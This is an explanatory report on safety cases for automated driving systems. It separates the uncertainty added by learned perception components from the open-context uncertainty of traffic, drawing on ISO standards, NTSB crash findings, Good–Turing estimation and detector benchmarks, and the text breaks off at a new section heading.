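# Separating AI-Specific Uncertainty from Open-Context Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Automated Driving

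## What does it take to show that an automated vehicle is safe in open traffic?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human performing the driving task. If a car with an ADS fails to brake for a pedestrian, its engineers can retrain the neural network that detects people in camera images, fit a different sensor, or rewrite a requirement that did not cover the situation. They can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they designed the system. The right repair depends on the cause of the failure. The camera may have delivered a blank image, which retraining cannot fix, or the network may misclassify people in wheelchairs however good the camera is.

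The right repair therefore depends on the source of the failure. Some uncertainty about a vehicle exists only because it contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of programming it by hand. This AI-specific uncertainty includes uncertainty about the training data and about how the component will respond to new inputs. Other uncertainty would affect any automated vehicle, however its software was made, because traffic is an open context, an environment that nobody can describe completely at design time and that keeps changing. Open-context uncertainty includes unforeseen scenarios, sensor limits, incomplete specifications and misuse. Engineers disagree about how cleanly the two kinds can be separated, and Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue for a clear separation.

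### The parts of an automated driving system

Most descriptions of an ADS start from a pipeline. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which a perception module uses these data to detect and classify objects, mark out the drivable area and estimate how fast surrounding road users are moving. A prediction module forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds. A planning module then generates a trajectory, and a control layer converts it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Detailed maps often supply some of the information that the perception module would otherwise have to work out from sensor data.

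Errors in one stage of this pipeline affect the stages after it. If perception misses a pedestrian, prediction doesn't forecast that person's movement, and planning produces a trajectory that ignores them. The car can then hit the pedestrian even if the planner works as designed.

Developers use machine learning most often for perception, because rules for recognising a person in a grid of pixels are very hard to write by hand. They often use it for prediction too. Planning is more mixed. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), path planning in modular systems still relies mostly on rules, which often adapt poorly to the variety of real traffic. Control usually relies on conventional algorithms. The survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) also describes hybrid designs, in which a neural network proposes points along a path and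 a conventional controller refines them.

Some developers use learned components for much more of the driving software. The robotaxi company Waymo puts a learned "foundation model" at the centre of its approach, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). In a diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026), that model takes in camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, predictions and driving actions. So "the learned component" can mean either one module among many or most of the driving software, depending on the developer.

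### Risk and the safety case

Nobody in this field takes "safe" to mean free of risk. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk in its standard ISO 21448 as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. In probabilistic safety analysis, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes, risk often means expected harm. If each kind of harm *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* per kilometre and severity *s<sub>i</sub>* on some common scale, then

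risk = *p*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>n</sub>s<sub>n</sub>*.

A rare harm can weigh as much in this sum as a frequent one, provided that it is severe enough.

Safety is usually defined as the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO calls a risk unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so engineering alone cannot set the threshold. Developers have to turn the threshold into something they can check, which ISO calls an acceptance criterion. For example, they might use traffic statistics to decide that one accident per so many kilometres is reasonable. They then set a validation target, such as a certain number of test hours without hazardous behaviour, to argue that the car meets the criterion. The residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, never reaches zero in open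 traffic, so the argument is about whether it is low enough.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for a robotaxi might claim that the car avoids pedestrians throughout its operational design domain (ODD), break that claim down into claims about sensors, software and operations, and support each with test results or analyses. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft UN regulation on automated driving emphasises such an argument and does not prescribe a single performance figure. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules built on this approach on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk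 and, according to UN News (2026), must keep monitoring and reporting performance once the vehicles are on the road.

A safety case can be wrong because its evidence is thin, a step in its reasoning fails, or the traffic it describes changes after release. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the resulting lack of confidence "assurance uncertainty". This is a property of the argument, so a car may be safe even when no one can justify the claim that it is.

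### How a low sun leads to a collision

Three documents from ISO divide up the causes of danger that a safety case has to address, with some overlap at the edges:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a random hardware failure or a systematic fault such as a software bug.
- ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses of the intended function in a system that may have no fault at all.
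- ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends the other two for AI elements and leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level.

The causal model in ISO 21448 matters most here, because when a car fails to detect a pedestrian, usually no part is broken. Take a car driving west on a winter afternoon with the sun just above the road. Its camera can handle only a limited range of brightness, so a dark figure close to the sun disappears into a patch of white pixels. This limit is a functional insufficiency. It is also present at noon, but does no harm then. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into a problem.

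When the perception module fails to report a pedestrian, ISO calls the error an output insufficiency because it is still confined to one element of the system. Its consequences depend on the rest of the car. If a radar detects the person and the car brakes, the camera's weakness is a multiple-point insufficiency, meaning that it is dangerous only in combination with a weakness elsewhere. If no other element compensates, the car holds its speed, which is hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. Harm occurs only if a pedestrian is also in the path and nobody averts the collision. ISO classes these two conditions as contributing factors and treats the hazard created by the vehicle's behaviour as the source of the harm.

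Some invented figures show how the links combine. Suppose the sun shines into the lens once every 1,000 kilometres, a pedestrian is in the path in one of every 10,000 such episodes, and the car fails to brake in half of those. A collision then occurs on average once every 20 million kilometres (1,000 × 10,000 × 2). Keeping the car off the road around sunset, which narrows the ODD, makes glare less frequent. Adding a radar makes the car fail to brake less often. Retraining the network on backlit scenes may do the same, but only where the pixels still carry some trace of the person. The frequency of pedestrians depends on the street, so engineers can change it only by choosing other streets.

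Rewriting a requirement is the right fix when the weakness lies in the description of the task. ISO 21448 calls this a specification insufficiency, meaning that the description of the required behaviour is wrong or incomplete. One of the standard's examples is an uncommon road sign that the car cannot handle because the specification omits it. The other type of functional insufficiency in the standard is a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range or a computer's speed.

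The low sun can fall under either heading. If the requirement was to detect pedestrians "in daylight", and nobody considered that the sun might be in the camera's frame, the specification was incomplete. If the requirement included that condition and the camera cannot cope with it, the performance is inadequate. The crash would look the same in both cases, so an investigator could tell them apart only by reading the requirements. The distinction also does not show whether machine learning is at fault, because a performance insufficiency can come from the lens as easily as from the neural network.

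Misuse enters the model at two places. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a city may create the triggering condition, which ISO calls direct misuse. A driver who falls asleep while supervising an assistance system does not create that condition but removes a chance of averting the harm, which ISO calls indirect misuse.

In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's FSD software in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants. FSD is a driver assistance system and not an ADS, since the driver remains responsible, but it illustrates the chain well because it relies on cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the conditions that impaired its view or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The crashes therefore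 exposed weaknesses in both the cameras' performance in poor visibility and the function that should have detected the poor performance and warned the driver. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the warning function might have affected three of the nine crashes.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The once-in-20-million figure is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three ways that knowledge can fall short.

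Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness in a model of a process. Even if engineers knew that a pedestrian is present in one of every 10,000 episodes, they would not know whether one will be present in the next episode. More data will not remove this uncertainty as long as they keep the same model.

Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that one is aware of. The true frequency might be one in 10,000 or one in 4,000, and the engineers know that they have only an estimate. Observation reduces this uncertainty. If the encounters are independent and rare, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√*n* after *n* encounters. The error is therefore about 10% after a hundred encounters and 1% after ten thousand, so each tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many.

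Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant. For example, a wet road might reflect the sun into the lens from below at times of day when the direct sun is harmless, and nobody has thought of it. The total would then be too low even if every number in the calculation were correct, because a term would be missing. Counting more pedestrians at sunset would not reveal the missing term.

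Gansch and Adee, who work at the car supplier Bosch, illustrate three kinds of uncertainty with a universe of two planets. If both are ideal point masses and someone knows their starting positions and velocities, Newton's laws give every later position exactly. An observer who ignores the laws and repeatedly records the positions gets only a probability of finding a planet in a given region. That uncertainty is aleatory, and it comes from the choice of model, since the universe is the same in both cases. If the planets are lumpy, the point-mass model is inaccurate and the uncertainty is epistemic. If a third planet disturbs the orbits, the uncertainty is ontological, because both models left out something that exists.

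Likewise, a pedestrian's step off the kerb may be random in a model that contains only positions, and partly predictable in one that also includes gaze and walking pace. Gansch and Adee concede that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is also blurred. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether a model is inaccurate or incorrect, and how surprising a new observation is. They suggest measuring surprise formally with conditional entropy, *H*(system | model), the average information about the system's behaviour that is still missing given the model. But engineers can estimate this quantity only from behaviour they have observed or imagined, so it is a poor guide to whatever they have left out.

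Under ISO 21448, developers search for unknown triggering conditions, deal with those they find by changing the design or restricting its use, and then argue that dangerous encounters with the remaining ones are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid think some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in systems this complex. Gansch and Adee expect little help against these conditions from redundant sensors or from networks that estimate their own uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. They put more weight on observing vehicles after release. Regulators face the same limit. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise, but Tesla can list only those it has found.

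All three kinds of uncertainty occur with and without machine learning. Noise in a camera image is random whether a neural network or a hand-written filter processes it, and the category "person in a wheelchair" can be missing from a requirements document or from a training set's labels.

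## Which uncertainties would remain if nothing in the vehicle were learned?

If engineers wrote every component of an ADS by hand, including the rules that detect pedestrians in camera images, the car would probably drive badly. But the engineers would have no training data to worry about, and they could read every line of the car's logic. Any remaining uncertainty about its safety would be open-context uncertainty.

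### An environment that nobody can describe in full

*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) explains that no description of an open context can be complete, because the context contains infinitely many characteristics and interactions, and new ones can appear after release. Machine learning is only one of seven topics the paper lists that developers must address, and its argument does not depend on machine learning.

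The parts of traffic that engineers need to describe depend on the car. Metal structures beside the road matter if the car has radar, and heat radiation may matter only if a sensor responds to it. The choice of sensors depends on what the car is for and where it will drive, so engineers have to settle the purpose, the environment and the design together, with an incomplete picture of each. This incomplete knowledge also weakens statistical arguments from test drives, because a sample of traffic supports conclusions about all traffic only if it is representative in the respects that matter, and nobody has a full list of those respects.

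Anyone who defines an ODD faces the same problem. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that designers know the typical conditions and road users on a motorway. Designers may leave out cyclists because the law bans them from motorways, but a cyclist can still appear. Marko and colleagues consider every division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts wrong in principle, since anything physically possible can happen. Engineers still need such a division because a specification has to be finite.

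Hazards can at least be collected systematically. In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) identifies possible hazards by combining words such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" and "exploding" with a list of things that occur on and around roads. Czarnecki found footage of an exploding manhole, though the phrase sounds like nonsense, and of a pedestrian climbing out of a manhole. Searching for footage also turns up hazards that the word combinations missed. The resulting catalogue contains more than 300 hazardous conditions and over 1,000 recordings. People share such recordings because the events are unusual, so the recordings help identify hazards but don't reliably show how often each one occurs. Czarnecki does not expect the catalogue ever to be complete.

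Recordings from ordinary driving can also reveal triggering conditions that nobody had listed. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), experts examined scenes flagged by a statistical test. In 33 of 62 scenes from the test for missed objects, they could suggest a new triggering condition, such as a trailer loaded with cars. Another suggestion was an error in the reference labels, so some of the apparent discoveries may be labelling errors rather than road conditions. The experts could not explain the other 29 scenes, which may still contain triggering conditions.

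### The heavy tail

Rare events can be ignored if there are few of them. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, shows what happens if there are many. It compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The surprises come from a short list of types in one world and a very long list in the other. In both worlds, developers drive a billion test miles and fix every problem they see.

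| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between occurrences of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types seen in a billion test miles | all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | with luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

With the long list, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful repairs make the car only 1% better. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make the car acceptably safe. The car would also need a way to detect surprises and stay safe while it selects a response.

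The table does not show which list is closer to real traffic. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of the slides, and Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, still treat the heavy tail as a possibility. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects rare events in open traffic to have a heavy tail, and takes the robotaxi companies' reliance on remote human assistants as a tacit admission that there are too many such events to catch.

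That essay defines an edge case as something under-represented in the training data, which would make every edge case a problem of learning. Many of its examples would be just as difficult for a car with hand-written software, because a programmer from another city could leave them out as easily as a data set could. They include chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, students who run across a busy road just before lectures, and the "Pittsburgh Left", a local custom of letting the first left-turning driver go ahead of oncoming traffic.

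### Estimating what nobody has seen

It is possible to estimate how often a car will meet new types of scenario without knowing what they are. The method goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose that a record contains *n* encounters, and that *φ*<sub>1</sub> types of scenario occur in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter belongs to a type missing from the record, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) sets it out, is

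*φ*<sub>1</sub> / *n*.

If a car has *n* encounters in 100,000 km and 40 types occur exactly once, each further encounter has a probability of 40/*n* of being of a new type. The next 100,000 km bring about *n* more encounters, so the car should meet types missing from the record about 40 times.

This works because the expected number of types seen exactly once in the first 100,000 km equals the expected number of encounters in the next 100,000 km with types not seen in the first. If a type occurs at random, on average *λ* times per 100,000 km, the probability that it occurs exactly once in the first 100,000 km is *λe*<sup>−*λ*</sup>. The probability that it does not occur at all is *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>, and it would then occur *λ* times on average in the next 100,000 km, so the expected number of these later encounters is also *λe*<sup>−*λ*</sup>. Summing over all types gives the equality.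 The estimate therefore requires neither *λ* for any type nor the number of types.

Some of the 40 encounters will involve the same new type twice. The related Good–Toulmin formula estimates the number of distinct new types. For a second stretch as long as the first, the estimate is *φ*<sub>1</sub> − *φ*<sub>2</sub> + *φ*<sub>3</sub> − …, where *φ*<sub>k</sub> is the number of types seen exactly *k* times in the first stretch. If 15 types occurred twice and 6 occurred three times, the first three terms give 40 − 15 + 6 = 31.

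The method distinguishes Koopman's two worlds, even though developers in both see about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. In the world with the long list, about 990 types occur exactly once, so the estimate for the next billion miles is 990 new surprises, or one every 1.01 million miles. In the world with the short list, hardly any type occurs exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero.

All this depends on assumptions that can easily fail in traffic. The record has to be a random sample of the traffic the car will meet, an assumption that *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) makes explicit for training data. The frequency of each type also has to stay the same. If a city permits rental scooters the month after the record ends, the estimate is still 40 per 100,000 km because it uses only the old record, but the true figure may be several times higher.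 Encounters also have to be roughly independent, but one snowstorm can produce a dozen rare scenarios in an afternoon.

The result also depends on how people sort scenarios into types. If they record "animal on the road" as one type, a deer and a kangaroo count as two sightings of it. If they list species separately, each becomes a type seen once and the estimate rises. The count also omits any scenario that the sensors failed to register. Finally, the estimate does not account for severity, so the 40 new encounters could all be harmless or all be life-threatening.

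The nearest thing to an application on driving data seems to be a related calculation by Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* They compare finding every scenario type to completing a collection of football player pictures by drawing them at random. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with probability *p* to the known types, then simulate how many samples it takes to see every type with 99% probability. If *p* is much smaller than the other probabilities, the answer is roughly 4.6/*p*. For a motorway with 45 known types and *p* = 1/10,000, the simulation gave 46,561 samples. A developer who has 50,000 samples and finds no further type could stop looking for types that common. For types ten times rarer, about 513,000 samples are needed.

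Only one of the four distributions in the study comes from real driving, and it has six types. The people who compiled it had defined those types by hand, so their data could not contain a seventh. Hauer and colleagues also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. A heavy tail poses a further difficulty because their guarantee applies to each type separately and does not limit the combined frequency of all the types rarer than *p*, which is the quantity that Good–Turing estimates. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to include situations seen less often than a chosen minimum, but applies it to machine learning on sensor devices, not driving.

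### What the sensors leave open

A car can still fail in a scenario that engineers foresaw if its sensors deliver too little information. Koopman and Widen list limits that apply to any vehicle: sensors have a finite range, some objects hide others, not every radar pulse produces a return, and noise affects every measurement. Rain, fog and darkness often make these limits worse. A child behind a parked van may send no signal to any sensor, so even perfect recognition software could not detect the child. Engineers can only decide how slowly the car should pass the van, which requires guessing how often children step out.

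Engineers can respond to such a limit in radar by writing a rule by hand. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such rule. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this rule because the system might mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car and brake without cause in fast traffic. The 65 mph threshold is an engineer's decision, even if the software that interprets the camera images is learned.

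Radar measures speed well, which helps it pick out moving vehicles. But stopped cars, bridges and road signs all approach a moving car at that car's own speed, and radar often cannot tell whether there is room to drive underneath. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites test data from the company comma.ai in which overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic brakings. Ten is a small sample, but the problem is plausible because cars pass many more overhead structures than stopped vehicles. Suppose a car passes 1,000 bridges and signs for every stopped vehicle in its lane. If the system mistakes 1% of those structures for obstacles, the car brakes unnecessarily ten times for every stopped vehicle it meets.

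The choice is harder at higher speeds because the system has to decide from farther away, where, according to Ford, it is more likely to pick the wrong target. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet before a stationary vehicle to avoid it, assuming full braking on a dry road. At 74 mph, the same assumptions give about 205 feet. A stricter rule for when to brake prevents false alarms but misses more stopped cars. Better sensors can ease this trade-off. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, automatic braking must activate but need not prevent the collision.

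### What designers mean and what they write down

Engineers can check hand-written software against its specification line by line, and in principle they could prove that it meets the specification. The proof would still leave the semantic gap, which is the difference between what designers intend and what they write down.

Poddey and colleagues call the unspoken expectation the "aimed purpose" and the written version the "intended purpose", because automotive standards use "intended" for behaviour that someone has specified. The two can diverge at every step from product idea to requirements to code, because each step relies on assumptions that may be false. They call this divergence a deductive gap. Because of it, a car can pass every check against its specification and still not do what people wanted.

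Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example of how this could happen. A programmer might write the rule "Stop at a stop sign, wait until the way is clear, then proceed." This works for a sign on a fixed post, even if a pedestrian is leaning on it. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round to show "slow". A car that obeyed the written rule would drive into the roadworks. Its designers would see the mistake as soon as someone described the scene to them, but would not have thought of the scene themselves.

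Longer specifications help only up to a point, because people can usually say what a car should do in a particular situation but cannot list all the situations. They therefore fall back on general phrases such as "stop in a safe place", which can mean the hard shoulder in one setting and the middle of a lane in another. The behaviour of a complex system also emerges from the interaction of its many components, so each hand-written module could meet its own requirements while the car as a whole did something that no requirement describes.

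### Drivers who stop watching

Designers also have to predict how people will use the system. Ford's BlueCruise, a driver assistance system, combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways as long as they watch the road. On 24 February 2024, a Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 mph and killed its driver. Eight days later, another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph and killed both drivers. The NTSB found no record that the driver or the system braked before either impact.

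The Ford driver in San Antonio was looking at the car's infotainment screen. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired, probably using a phone, and speeding through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB concluded that both had relied too heavily on the automation. It had been investigating similar crashes since 2016, so the misuse was foreseeable.

Ford did foresee it, and fitted a camera that tracks the driver's gaze. The system issued an alert after the driver had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away for 96% of the time without triggering an alert. The system also could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen. The weakness was therefore partly in the specification, which treated looking towards the road as paying attention to it.

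The NTSB's report is dated 31 March 2026. In announcing the findings, NTSB (2026) called for federal performance standards, mandatory crash-data recording, better detection of distraction and changes to BlueCruise. Neither Ford nor the regulators have to follow these recommendations.

An ADS does not need an attentive driver, but people can still misuse it. Koopman and Widen mention an operator who tries to activate a motorway-only system on a road with cross traffic, and want the system itself to prevent this. Engineers can often foresee such misuse but not its frequency, which depends on how people respond to a product they have not used yet.

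### Change after release

Even a complete description of today's traffic would go out of date. Marko and colleagues argue that manufacturers must keep improving vehicles they have already sold because of new road signs, new traffic rules and newly discovered ways of attacking the software. A hand-written program cannot interpret a sign that its programmers never saw. Poddey and colleagues conclude that validation can no longer be a one-time task.

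Updates add uncertainty because correcting one function can disturb another that had worked well, so engineers have to retest the whole vehicle. Over time, updates and hardware changes also produce many variants of the same model. Marko and colleagues expect manufacturers to keep only the common variants on site and to test the rest on virtual copies, which are useful only if they resemble the real cars closely enough.

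Monitoring the fleet can show that the old evidence no longer holds. If previously unrecorded types of scenario suddenly become more frequent, the Good–Turing estimate from the original test drives is no longer valid. But monitoring works only if the vehicles record the relevant events and somebody finds them in a very large amount of data.

### A definition of safety for cars without drivers

Koopman and Widen argue that older definitions of safety rely on a human driver to handle much of this. They identify four features of automated vehicles that the definitions miss or only partly cover.

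One remaining uncertainty comes from the open world. The process in ISO 21448 relies on developers dealing with enough of the unknown scenarios before release, which may be impossible if the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, allows for considerable uncertainty at release and requires developers to track safety indicators in the field.

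The vehicle would also have to enforce its own operating limits. A conventional safety case covers "a given environment" and relies on a person to keep the system within it, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. An ADS must itself notice when it is leaving its ODD, and it must respond safely even when it can't avoid leaving, as in a sudden downpour. Koopman and Widen stress that learned components are bad at recognising unfamiliar situations. A car with only hand-written software would have a similar problem, because it could check only for limits that somebody had thought to specify.

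Automated vehicles also join a loose system of other road users, emergency services and infrastructure that their designers do not control. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may avoid a collision and still block a fire engine, as robotaxis in San Francisco have done. A definition of harm that covers only injuries from the car's own malfunction excludes harm caused by blocking emergency services.

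Finally, a calculation of total risk can hide legal and ethical constraints. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 20 of 100 people killed were pedestrians before, 40 of 50 would be afterwards. Total risk, the sum of probability times severity, would fall, but many people would reject the result.

They therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, usually including a limit on total risk. They define risk to include patterns of loss as well as single losses, weighted by their importance to the people affected. Their definition of a safety case no longer mentions a given environment, and safety engineering covers the vehicle's whole life.

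Koopman and Widen argue against reaching the same result by reading the old definitions generously. Although "unreasonable risk" already appeals to society's moral concepts, companies that mainly want to comply with a standard have an incentive to choose the cheapest reading. Their own proposal would be demanding for developers, who would have to find out which constraints society will impose. Some of those constraints may come from future court decisions, so engineers could not know them even if all the car's software were hand-written.

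## What uncertainty does a learned component add?

To make a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, developers collect images, have people label the objects in them, adjust the network until its output matches the labels, and test it on images they held back from training. The finished network runs in the car until a newer version replaces it. Each of these steps can introduce errors that no engineer wrote and nobody can find by reading the software.

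### Collecting images

The training images are a small sample of what the car will encounter. Many data sets contain no electric scooters, for example, because nobody foresaw them. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, expect a network trained on such data to classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. The prediction module might then predict that the rider will move at walking pace.

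Developers use synthetic images to fill some gaps in their data because they cannot collect enough images of real accidents. But a network may respond differently to simulated and real scenes. For a driverless train, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing the network's accuracy and its internal activity patterns on both kinds of image. It includes the second comparison because the first depends heavily on which images the engineers choose.

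A hand-written rule can cover objects without needing examples of them. The rule "Treat anything in the lane taller than 20 cm as an obstacle" covers scooters and kangaroos even if the programmer never thought of either. Hand-written software still has a weaker form of the same problem, because programmers forget cases and often tune a rule's numbers on recorded data. But a reviewer can read the rule and see what it covers.

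### Marking the objects

People then draw a box around each object and name its class, and they miss many objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used data sets, including the driving data sets KITTI and Cityscapes, in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Annotators first marked every object they could see, then drew boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. Experts who checked a sample of the images found that the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The new labels still missed 11.6% and 3.8%, respectively.

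Much of the KITTI figure arises because the experts counted objects in regions that the dataset's creators had marked as "don't care" areas. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the missing labels equal 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Most of the omissions are therefore small or ambiguous objects, but a few per cent of clearly visible objects is still a lot if some of them are pedestrians.

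The choice of labels greatly affected test scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, the detector YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the new ones. This is probably because detectors trained on KITTI had learned to ignore what its labellers ignored. Software can find some label errors automatically, but the best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested on Cityscapes found only 44% of them, and 72% of its alarms were false.

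Schnitzer and colleagues report that networks tolerate random label errors fairly well, and they worry more about systematic ones. If some annotators mark only the metal rails and others the whole track bed, the network has no consistent definition of a track to learn. A hand-written detector needs labels only for testing, so wrong labels cannot change how it behaves, though they can mislead its testers.

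### Adjusting the weights

A network's weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how it turns pixels into boxes. For each training image *x<sub>i</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, a loss function *ℓ* measures how far the network's output *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is from the labels. Training searches for weights *w* that make the average loss small:

*L*(*w*) = [*ℓ*(*f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *y*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *ℓ*(*f<sub>w</sub>*(*x<sub>n</sub>*), *y<sub>n</sub>*)] / *n*

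An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect *L*, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The average loss in this formula reflects how often something occurs in the data but not how much harm a mistake would cause. Missing a child counts no more than missing a parked car unless engineers give some errors extra weight. Abrecht and colleagues recommend considering such weights, but warn that emphasising rare, critical cases can make the network worse at common ones.

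Many different sets of weights reach nearly the same average loss, so two networks can have the same score and fail on different images. This problem is known as underspecification. Two programmers may also write different programs for the same task, but an engineer can read each program's code to see what it will do in a case that nobody has tested.

### Testing in conditions the network has not met

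Developers estimate how well the network generalises by testing it on images held out of training. The estimate is too high if neighbouring frames of one video are split between the training and test sets, because the network is then tested on near-copies of its training images. The Cityscapes dataset avoids this by keeping all images from a city in the same set. Even a test without this overlap supports conclusions only about images like those in the test.

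In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving data set BDD100K, then tested them without further training on fog, rain, snow and night images from another data set, ACDC. The table gives results for YOLO11m, which had the highest score in clear weather. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and averages the results for cars, buses, trucks and people.

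| Condition | Test images | Overall score | Pedestrians found | Pedestrian detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3,563 | 0.68 | 55% | 75% |
| Fog | 490 | 0.69 | 45% | 72% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 0.52 | 42% | 72% |
| Snow | 496 | 0.52 | 47% | 81% |
| Night | 487 | 0.32 | 36% | 74% |

At night, all five detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their clear-weather score. YOLO11m's pedestrian detections were about as reliable at night as by day, but it missed 64% of pedestrians at night, compared with 45% by day. The overall score can be misleading because it is an average. In the fog row, it rose slightly even though the share of pedestrians found fell by ten percentage points.

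Some of the night figures are based on very few objects. The night images contain only 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found five, so one truck changes the result by almost five percentage points. Detection of buses was also poor at night. Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to size, structure and lighting, but buses are larger than cars, and the training images contain 51 cars for every bus, so scarcity in the training data is at least as plausible an explanation.

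The study was meant to isolate the effect of weather, but the data set changed along with the weather, and the cameras, streets and labelling habits may have changed too. Testing on clear daytime images from ACDC would have shown how much that mattered. The results also cannot separate a gap in the training data from a limit of the camera, because night images contain less information. If another detector whose training also included night images did much better on the same test images, the gap in the training data would explain most of the loss. If it did no better, the camera would be the more likely cause.

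Overall scores of this kind also combine results over all possible confidence thresholds, whereas a car's software has to use a particular threshold to decide which detections to act on. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the scores therefore do not directly give a deployed detector's miss rate. It adds that test sets from real bad weather tend to be small. One of them, Foggy Driving, has 101 images.

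Darkness affects hand-written detectors too. A program that looks for edges fails when the contrast falls below its threshold, but engineers can read that threshold and estimate when that will happen. With a network, they have to find out by testing.

### Small changes in the image

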